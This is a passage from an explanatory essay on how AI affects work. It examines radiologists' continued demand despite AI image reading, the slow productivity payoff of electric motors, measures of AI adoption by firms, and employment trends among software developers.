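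θ^((γ + 1)/(γ + σ)) × s^((σ − 1)/(γ + σ))

Here θ is the task's importance to the job, s is the worker's skill at it, γ is how easily the worker can shift effort between tasks, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks within the job. The exponent on s is positive only when σ is above 1.

Suppose a consultant divides the week equally between analysing data and meeting clients, which matter equally to the job, and then becomes four times as skilled at analysis. Suppose also that γ is 1. If σ is 3, because clients readily accept more analysis in place of meetings, analysis grows from half of the week to two thirds. If σ is one third, because analysis is of little use until somebody explains it, its share of the week falls to one third. If σ is 1, the split stays equal. Koren and colleagues call the first case "Jevons' Paradox for knowledge work", and the cut-off of 1 works much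 as it did for price elasticity when wages were the only cost.

The rule is about a worker's own skill, but a tool that speeds up a task while leaving the worker in charge should have a similar effect. The rule also means that a survey of how workers spend their time today may be a poor guide to how they will spend it after AI arrives.

### Hinton's advice

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of AI he had helped to invent, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

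Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on the stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would do the diagnostic task, from his advice to stop training people. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on demand, medical law and radiologists' other work. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis and expected radiologists to work with AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

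### What AI learned to do with scans

The prediction held up much better than the advice. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in Works in Progress, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared 1,400 devices that use AI, Knowable Magazine reports. About three quarters of them, or roughly 1,050, were for radiology. The American College of Radiology lists only a little over 500 imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review, so the total depends on what one counts.

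Mousa found that in 2025 most of these models each did one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest CT scan (a set of cross-sectional X-rays) for a broken rib. About 60 per cent of the models were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these covered a minority of American scans. Accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital, and one model mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

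Others rate the technology more highly. Knowable Magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding doctors' performance, and a commentator quoted by Willison (2025) knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI. The commentator took this as a sign that the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete, and argued that people find the idea plausible mainly for jobs they don't know well.

A radiologist may still be useful when a machine reads scans more accurately, because the two miss different things. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines an AI that finds 95 per cent of the nodules in a set of lung scans, while radiologists find 90 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, the radiologists would find 90 per cent of the nodules that the AI missed, and together they would find 99.5 per cent of the total.

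Experience with an older technology suggests that the gain may be much smaller in practice. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, which are breast X-rays, in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, paid radiologists $7 more per mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. Yet at seven clinics that adopted it, doctors took 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists working with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68 per cent. Many of those using the software seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clear. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

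### Scans, trainees and pay

Ten years after Hinton's remark, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Chicago Booth Review reports backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings for radiologists, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes these numbers from a recruiting website for radiologists, which has an interest in the shortage. Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before.

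Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Mousa gives a figure of $520,000, probably for the previous year, and says this was 48 per cent higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that time, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

The number of radiologists has grown much less, by about 10 per cent in ten years. Recent national figures for scans are harder to find. The software company Rad AI expects its products to handle 80 million examinations a year and calls this 20 per cent of the American market, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). That would imply about 400 million examinations a year in all, but the figure comes from a vendor and does not show how the total has changed.

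The shortage extends to the technologists who operate the scanners, a job that image-interpreting software does not do. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for a labour market of its size.

### Why radiologists are still busy

Demand for scans probably responds strongly to speed. Around 2000, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year, radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs. The median wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Scans per insured American rose 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, mostly because doctors ordered more at each visit.

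With demand up 60 per cent, radiologists would have more work than before after a productivity gain of 27 per cent (1.60 ÷ 1.27 = 1.26), but less after a gain of 98 per cent (1.60 ÷ 1.98 = 0.81). These figures combine data from one Canadian hospital with national American totals, and the use of CT scans may have grown faster than that of other scans. They still suggest that a large enough time saving could reduce the number of workers needed even in a field where demand is growing quickly.

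Part of the growth in scans has little to do with speed or price. The doctor who orders a scan does not pay for it and may order one to avoid a lawsuit. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), health policy researcher Eric Christensen describes imaging as a "diagnostic shortcut" for emergency doctors who lack time for a full examination. The Affordable Care Act also added patients by widening insurance coverage.

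Ageing may by itself explain only a small part of the growth in scans, though it is the explanation people give most often. Older Americans have scans at least twice as often as everyone else, and the share of Americans aged 65 and over rose from roughly 15 to 18 per cent over the past decade or so. If older people have scans at twice the rate of everyone else, that shift raises scans per person by about 3 per cent, and at three times the rate by about 5 per cent. Population growth adds to this, but these increases are far smaller than the 60 per cent rise of the early 2000s.

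A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as overseeing scans, advising other doctors and teaching. By the bottleneck formula, instant image reading would raise a radiologist's output by at most 56 per cent. A reader of Mousa's article objected that much of the other time went on teaching and hands-on procedures, which many radiologists don't do, and that the total time included meals. If reading takes up two thirds of a typical radiologist's real work, instant reading could at most triple output.

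The objection has some support. *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the share of radiologists who perform no interventional procedures, such as guiding a catheter through a blood vessel, rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023, so procedures cannot be protecting the jobs of that half.

AI may also save less reading time than you might expect from its accuracy. Langlotz points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow reading down, because radiologists have to work out which findings are false. In a Euronews report (2024), Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania compared such tools to a passenger who points out everything on the road. Radiologists are likely to check the software's work in any case, because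 they may be held responsible for a missed cancer.

Finally, law and insurance keep a doctor involved. The FDA clears most products only as assistants to a doctor who reads the scan and signs the report. Software that works alone must meet a much higher standard, and its maker must prove that it will refuse images it cannot judge reliably. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Malpractice insurers often won't cover diagnoses that software makes by itself, since one fault could harm many patients at once. Payment also seems to shape what hospitals buy. *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports the data company's findings that reimbursement decides which imaging tools spread and that hospitals are buying them to get through more scans with the radiologists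 they have.

### Is radiology a special case?

Gans sees the survival of radiologists' jobs as good news for other occupations. Radiology was among the jobs most obviously at risk, so if it is doing well, people in other jobs should be more confident, though he says the signal is far from perfect.

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West, 2025) argues that radiologists have protections most workers lack. The law forbids customers to replace them, insurers refuse to pay for a replacement, and the malpractice system punishes anyone who tries. In a random sample of ten AI radiology products, patients could not legally use any without a professional, and doctors could bill for only one, in combination with their own work. On this view, radiologists have kept their jobs partly because hospitals have not been allowed to test whether they could do without them.

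One critic replied to West that the more realistic threat was a hospital sending scans to an AI company, since patients were never likely to buy the software themselves. West answered that a licensed person would still have to make the diagnosis. The critic suggested that the rules might exist because the products were not yet good enough, in which case the rules would also be evidence about the technology. West partly agreed but thought that the bar for medical devices was very high whatever their quality.

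The two sides are closer than they seem, because Garicano counts legal responsibility among the things that hold a bundle of tasks together. A job in which the law requires a professional's signature therefore has a strong bundle almost by definition. But a legislature can change a billing rule in a year, so protection that depends on such a rule is less durable than protection that comes from doctors' need to consult each other.

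Some employers would like the rules to change. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the regulatory obstacles were dealt with (Hall, 2026, *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*). Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

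The number of radiologists is a poor guide to which explanation is right. West notes that their supply is artificially limited, so a fall in demand would show up first in their pay. Pay has risen, which makes it unlikely that AI has reduced demand so far. But rising pay is compatible with every explanation above, so researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart.

| If radiologists are still busy mainly because… | …one would expect to see |
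|---|---|
| faster results lead doctors to order more scans | more scans per patient at hospitals that cut their waiting times than at similar hospitals that did not |
| most of the job is not reading images | radiologists who use AI spending less time on images and more on other tasks |
| AI saves little time | about the same number of scans per radiologist with and without AI |
| law and insurance require a doctor | fewer vacancies and lower pay soon after a state or country drops the requirement |

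The last of these tests is the hardest to run, because regulators allow few products to work without a doctor. One of them, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage and stops if the picture is poor, and its maker covers clinics against the software's mistakes. The task is so narrow that it is hard to generalise from. If regulators let a hospital system like Katz's use AI alone on ordinary X-rays, comparing it with similar hospitals elsewhere would give much better evidence of how far the rules have been protecting radiologists' jobs.

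## How long a new technology takes to change work

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists may have been wrong, or only too early. After a technology is invented, firms have to start using it, workers have to come to rely on it for much of their work, and firms have to reorganise around it before employment changes. Each step takes time. A program that reads receipts might exist for two years before any accountancy firm buys it. Tax preparers might try it on a few simple returns, then take another three years to use it on most returns. The office could still employ as many people as before, each with a little more free time. It would need fewer preparers only once it changed how it worked, for example by having clients photograph their own receipts and giving one preparer the checking that four used to share.

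Employment tends to change after firms reorganise their work, rather than when a technology is invented or first used. But a firm that expects to need fewer people can stop hiring before it reorganises. People who argue about how quickly AI is changing work often measure one of these stages and draw conclusions about another.

### Electric motors in American factories

The electric motor is the best-known case of a long delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David adapted this remark in *Computer and Dynamo*, observing that in 1900 dynamos, the machines that generate current, were everywhere except in the economic statistics.

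*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electric motors. A steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft, which was called group drive. Others gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts, which was called unit drive. Engineers were already debating unit drive in 1895, but it became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s.

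Electric motors supplied less than half of one per cent of factory power at the end of the 1880s, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Devine gives figures for later years that compare the spread of motors with work and output in American manufacturing.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Hours worked (1899 = 100) | Output (1899 = 100) | Output per hour (1899 = 100) |
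|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 139 | 158 | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 174 | 222 | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 165 | 364 | 220 |

Between 1899 and 1919, the share of factory power supplied by electric motors rose from almost nothing to more than half, and output per hour of work rose by 28 per cent. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 per cent, as factories made 64 per cent more goods with 5 per cent fewer hours of work.

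### Why the gains waited for new factories

Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little money. Fuel was 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, and group drive, in which one motor ran several machines, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. The saving was therefore less than 1 per cent of total cost, too small to change prices or employment much.

The larger gains came from changes that owners could make once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that workers carried materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could move through space that belts had filled, and a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a whole room of them. Manufacturers who had made the change reported in 1901 that they were producing 20 to 30 per cent more, or better, with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

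Most factories took another twenty years or more to follow, and Devine found a Maine shoe factory that still ran on line shafts in 1962. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to the cost of scrapping the buildings and engines that many owners had and that still worked. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

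Owners also depended on other industries. Toolmakers had to redesign lathes and presses for motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919 power companies supplied the electricity for 57 per cent of motor capacity. By David's figures, the real price of power fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902 and by about 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920. Some power companies also supplied know-how. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge.

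Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. Hourly pay in industry, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so factories had a new reason to save labour. David and Wright attribute the surge to both changes together. They found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, but this does not separate the two causes, because both reached every industry. Industries that electrified more also got more output from each unit of capital, which is better evidence for electricity's role because higher wages alone would not explain it.

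The fall in hours didn't last either, and by 1953 American factories were using almost 50% more hours of labor than in 1929. A forecaster could have drawn a different conclusion about electricity and factory work from the figures for each of the years 1919, 1929 and 1953.

### The productivity J-curve

Besides buying machines, a firm that reorganises pays to retrain staff, clean up its data and try out procedures, some of which fail. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this spending distorts productivity figures because accountants record it as a running cost rather than an investment.

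Suppose that 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years the firm takes ten of them off production to build a new system, and recorded output falls to 90. In the fourth year all 100 are back at their usual work and, with the new system, make 120 units. Recorded output per worker falls by 10 per cent and later jumps by 33 per cent. But productivity never fell, because the ten were building a system that recorded output left out. The later jump is also larger than the true gain in productivity, because part of the extra output is the return on the 20 worker-years spent building the system, just as part of a factory's output is the return on its machines.

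Economists measure productivity growth as what is left over after they account for labour and capital:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in labour) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

While firms are building a new system, statistics don't count it as output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, statistics don't count the system as capital even though firms are using it to produce output, so measured productivity growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error falls and then rises in a J shape. It disappears in the long run, once firms add to these uncounted assets at a steady rate.

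Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) use share prices to estimate firms' hidden assets. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the model counts some of the difference as unrecorded training, data and processes. They estimate that by the end of 2017 American productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than official figures showed, because of hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software. That estimate depends on investors being right. If share prices also reflect excitement or a lack of competition, the model counts those as capital too, which is a serious risk when applying it during an AI boom.

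The J-curve in productivity also affects jobs. While firms are building new systems, they need people both to build them and to keep doing the old work. Labour per unit of output can therefore rise before it falls, and a technology that will later cut jobs may at first support them.

### How many people and firms use AI

Published figures for AI use by businesses range from a quarter to nine tenths. Benaich (2026) compares three of them in *AI adoption in 2026* and concludes that there is no single adoption rate. The lowest of the three comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied charts the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A fourth figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

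| Share using AI | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | American businesses that used AI in any function in the previous two weeks, September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| 55.9% | American businesses in the records of Ramp, a payments company, that paid for an AI product in September 2026 | Benaich |
| 69% | Firms in four countries, according to their executives, early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
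| Nearly 90% | Respondents to a McKinsey survey whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function, May–June 2026 | Benaich |

Much of the difference between estimates of AI adoption comes from which businesses are sampled. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's figure covers only the businesses in its own payment records, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as more than half of all businesses. The Census survey is the most representative, and most American businesses are small. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, but only 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49 did. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at such firms.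 *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18 per cent of firms, but at 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight.

Workers have adopted generative AI faster than their employers. About 41 per cent of people used it for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Some of them presumably use it without anyone at their firm thinking to report it.

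The trend is also easy to misread. The Census figure rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025, then to about 18 per cent almost at once. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, explains that the jump came from a change in the question's wording. The Bureau had asked about AI used to produce goods and services, then began asking about AI used in any business function. Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

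### How much they use it

In these figures, a firm that drafts an occasional email with AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt a department around it. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey use AI regularly, but the average is 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. If AI sped up only the work done in those hours, the bottleneck formula would limit the gain in output to about 4 per cent, even if that work became instant. The real limit may be higher, because an hour with AI can replace several hours without it.

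Hours at the keyboard also become a poorer measure as people hand whole tasks to AI agents, which plan and carry out the steps. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, the study that compared exposure scores with job advertisements, measures agents' work in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. The study counts a token as agentic if it is part of a response that ends with a call to an outside software tool, for instance to run code or query a database.

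Total use rose from 21.4 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to 483.3 trillion in September 2026, even though the last month's count covers only 27 days. The agentic share rose from 8.5 per cent to 76.8 per cent, which means agentic use grew about 200-fold and all other use less than sixfold.

OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's tokens, and its users, who choose among hundreds of models, are probably more technical than most. Its mix can also change sharply, as when the agentic share reached 15.4 per cent in May 2025 and was back at 8.5 per cent a month later. Token counts exaggerate the share of requests that go to agents, because agent and coding requests used five to six times as many tokens as others in a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026. At that ratio, 76.8 per cent of tokens would be roughly 35 to 40 per cent of requests, and the 8.5 per cent of a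 year earlier would be about 2 per cent, so the rise is still very large. A group of early users has moved to intensive use, but the data don't measure whether their employers have changed how many people they need.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity?

People who expect a slow transition think firms adopting AI face obstacles like those the factory owners faced. A firm has to work out which tasks to give to AI, who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes, and its staff have to learn when to trust the AI's work. Insurers and billing rules can also keep a person in the job, as they have in radiology.

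Office computers are a more recent example than motors. According to David, personal computers had caught up with earlier mainframes by 1990, but offices still worked much as before. Many firms used the new machines as terminals for the old mainframe, much as factories had used motors to turn old shafts. Typists produced better-looking documents, but this did little to change how groups worked together.

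AI may change work faster than electric motors did because it runs on computers and phones that people already have. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit of motors. Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread faster than any other technology with comparable modern data, including the personal computer and the internet. Unlike a motor, AI can also help make the things it needs to be useful, such as the software that connects it to a firm's records. Coding already accounts for a third of the tokens in OpenRouter's 2026 sample.

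New firms may matter even more, since they have no old arrangements to replace. Small manufacturers putting up new buildings were sometimes the power companies' main source of growth, and Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more.

Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1990s. Critics of David's comparison between computers and electricity said that computers were spreading, and getting cheaper, much faster than electricity had. He replied that the share of factory power from motors that drove tools directly grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, while computers' share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. But he had to extrapolate the 1997 value from data that ended in 1992, and over the years with data the computer share grew by about 31 per cent a year. David himself warned that such matches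 are probably coincidences and that nobody can predict the path of one technology from the history of another.

AI runs on devices people already have, which helps explain why first use has been fast. Those devices do less to speed up reorganising work, which depends on what is holding a firm back. AI can help write software that a firm lacks, but better AI will not make a court much quicker to decide who pays for a wrong diagnosis. A marketing agency could probably rearrange its work within months, while a hospital might need many years, so a single date for AI's effect on jobs is likely to be wrong for most occupations.

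### What a quiet start can tell a forecaster

So far, most firms report that AI has had no effect on jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 per cent of the answers were that AI had raised employment, 2.0 per cent that it had cut employment and 95.7 per cent that there had been no change. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

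This is good evidence against immediate large losses but poor evidence about what comes later. Suppose a forecaster starts with three equally likely possibilities and then sees three years without large job losses.

| Possibility | Chance before | Chance of three quiet years if true | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never changes employment much | 33% | 95% | 49% |
| AI cuts employment after about ten years | 33% | 90% | 46% |
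| AI cuts employment at once | 33% | 10% | 5% |

Early years with little change in employment nearly rule out a rapid effect on jobs, but they hardly help distinguish a harmless technology from one whose effects are delayed, since the two look alike at first. Low productivity growth is just as ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that it could mean the technology is at the bottom of a J-curve, with gains still to come, or that people have overrated it.

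Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise output at their firms by 0.8 per cent and productivity by 1.4 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, which is close to what the employment equation gives. Employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. Both groups are making these predictions with little experience of their own firms after a reorganisation.

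Firms are better at predicting their own first use. Early in 2025 about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and actual use matched that figure by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The following winter firms expected use to reach 22 per cent within six months. It was still between 17 and 20 per cent up to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but had passed 24 per cent by October. Whether the forecast looked too high or too low therefore depended on when it was checked.

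A forecast about jobs can look wrong about the direction of change when it is only wrong about the timing. Someone who predicted in 1899 that electricity would let factories grow without using more labour would have seen hours worked rise by 74 per cent over the next twenty years. The prediction would have looked wrong in 1919 but right in 1929. Conversely, people who concluded from the spread of cash machines that bank tellers' jobs were safe seemed right until customers started banking on their phones.

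The same ambiguity makes a failed forecast easy to excuse, because the forecaster can always say that the job losses are late. To rule out this excuse, a forecaster has to name in advance an earlier sign, such as firms assigning fewer people to each project, and a date by which it should appear.

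## Software developers since ChatGPT

Software developers use AI more heavily than almost anyone else. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) cites figures from early 2025 showing that more than a third of queries to the AI model Claude concerned tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4 per cent of American workers. Developers also lack radiologists' legal protection, because people can write and sell most software without a licence. Job losses should therefore appear early among developers if AI cuts jobs wherever firms are free to use it, but developers should be among the first to benefit if cheaper production raises demand enough to add jobs, as it once did in cotton mills.

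### Two and a half million developers

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counted 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bessen also found that the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3 per cent a year.

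For small changes, the employment equation becomes a subtraction:

growth in employment = growth in output − growth in output per worker

At growth rates of 9.3 and 6.0 per cent, the number of developers should have grown by about 3.1 per cent a year (1.093 divided by 1.06). But Bessen reports an increase from 2.1 million to 2.5 million in a little over three years, which is about 5.5 per cent a year. Growth of 3.1 per cent would have added about 220,000 developers, roughly half of that increase.

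The mismatch may arise because the 9.3 per cent covers a longer period than the 6.0 per cent. Bessen doesn't say which years the higher figure covers.

| Years the 9.3 per cent might cover | Growth in output per developer, per year | Implied growth in developers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| 2003–2025 | about 4.2% | 4.9% |

The longer period is more likely. Crane and Soto found that employment in a wider group of coding jobs grew by just under 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT, which fits the second row. If so, Bessen's report gives no separate figure for output since ChatGPT, and output would need to have grown by almost 12 per cent a year to match both the productivity figure and the headcount. The headcount may also be slightly inaccurate. It is far above the official count from employers, so it probably comes from the monthly household survey, where comparing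 one month with another can exaggerate a change.

### How economists measure software output

Bessen's output figure is spending on software, adjusted for changes in its price. If spending rises by 5 per cent in a year and prices fall by 4 per cent, output grows by 9.4 per cent (1.05 ÷ 0.96). If prices really fall by only 2 per cent, output grows by 7.1 per cent.

Software prices are hard to measure. A new version of a program usually does more than the old one, so statisticians have to judge how much better it is to tell whether it got cheaper. Firms also write many programs for their own use. These have no price, so statisticians value them largely by what they cost to write. If a developer at such a firm starts writing twice as much software for the same salary, the firm's spending doesn't change, and the gain appears in measured output only if the price index for software falls.

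An error in the price index does not affect the count of developers. It changes output and output per developer by the same proportion, so it cancels out when the growth rate of one is subtracted from that of the other. But the comparison is true by definition, like the employment equation, so it can't explain why jobs grew, which is what Bessen uses it for. Output would have grown faster than output per developer even if the new developers had produced nothing. To show that cheaper software created the jobs, a researcher would have to separate the software people bought because it was cheaper from the software they bought because they were richer or had a new kind of phone.

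The measured productivity gain is also small compared with the gains of 30 or 50 per cent or more in the case studies Bessen cites. After three years of growth at 6.0 per cent a year instead of 3.9, output per developer is only about 6 per cent higher than it would have been. Either most of AI's effect has not yet reached the national figures, or the figures do not measure it.

Bessen argues that demand absorbed a 150 per cent rise in output per developer between 2003 and 2025, so a further 50 per cent rise should also add jobs. But the earlier rise took 22 years, and AI might bring the next 50 per cent in two or three. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. A fast enough improvement could therefore cut jobs temporarily, even if demand is elastic in the long run.

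### Developers and programmers

Counts from employers show much less growth. The 2025 figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and most of the 2024 figures are on Salary by Occupation, a website that republishes the agency's data.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2.0% |
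| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16.1% |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 199,800 | 186,740 | −6.5% |
| Web developers | 78,860 | 70,190 | −11.0% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,400 | 113,330 | +1.7% |
| All five | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | −0.2% |

The number of software developers rose, but the five occupations together had slightly fewer workers than a year before. The survey leaves out self-employed people. It also combines answers collected over three years, so a sharp rise or fall in employment would show up slowly in its results.

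Some of the growth in the number of developers probably comes from changes in job titles. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need, design the software and keep it running, while programmers write, modify and test the code. As firms combine these duties, a programmer may become a developer without moving to a new job. Crane and Soto's results are consistent with this. Their group of "coders" has about 5.7 million people and includes developers, programmers, web developers, database administrators and several other occupations. Its growth slowed from nearly 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT to about 1 per cent a year after, which would mean fewer than 200,000 additional coders in the period when Bessen counts over 400,000 additional developers.

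The number of programmers was falling long before AI could write useful code. Full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007, according to FRED. Data USA's *Computer programmers*, which uses a different count, shows a fall from 427,639 in 2018 to 297,506 in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 10 per cent by 2035, partly because of demand for software to build AI. It expects the number of programmers to keep falling, by 7.3 per cent, according to Wagedex, which republishes the bureau's data.

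None of these counts shows a collapse. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, Lemire (2026) reports that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021.

### Vacancies for senior and junior developers

Job advertisements have swung much more than employment. The recruitment site Indeed publishes a daily index of software vacancies, set at 100 for February 2020. The index fell from a peak of 233.8 in the hiring boom to a low of 61.1 in May 2025, then rose to 81.6 in November 2026, according to *Learning to Code in 2026* by Boot.dev, a company that sells programming courses. The latest figure is a third above the low but still about a fifth below the level before the pandemic.

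Indeed's research group, Hiring Lab, dates the recovery in software vacancies from the release of Claude Code in February 2025. From then to the middle of 2026, software vacancies rose by almost 15 per cent, while all vacancies fell by 7 per cent. The researchers say this does not prove that AI agents caused the recovery, but they think the timing is too striking to ignore.

They also describe the rebound as concentrated in senior roles, which accounted for 71 per cent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. But Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) classed 69.3 per cent of all software vacancies in the first quarter of 2026 as senior and only 4.5 per cent as entry-level. If both studies used the same classification, senior vacancies grew at about the same rate as the rest. The larger shift towards senior roles came between 2019 and 2025, when their share of technology vacancies rose by 9 percentage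 points. This was mostly at the expense of mid-level jobs, whose share fell by 7.7 points. The entry-level share fell by little more than one point because it was already very small.

Beginners have still had a harder time than other developers. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (2026) reports a 27 per cent fall in vacancies for beginners over four years, starting near the top of the boom, and a jump in senior developers' pay. According to LinkedIn figures reproduced by Boot.dev, in December 2025 firms were hiring software engineers at 93 per cent of the average rate for 2016, about the same as for all jobs, but entry-level engineers at only 78 per cent. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), though researchers who study payroll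 records disagree about how much of such falls is due to AI.

### The end of the boom, interest rates and tax

Much of the fall in demand for software developers came before ChatGPT could have affected it. Software vacancies more than doubled during the pandemic, when people shopped, worked and entertained themselves online more, and firms then found they had hired too many people. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, which made it harder for unprofitable firms to keep expanding. An economist at Indeed told CIO Dive that AI didn't cause the bust in technology hiring but "might be preventing it from recovering" as fast as it otherwise would.

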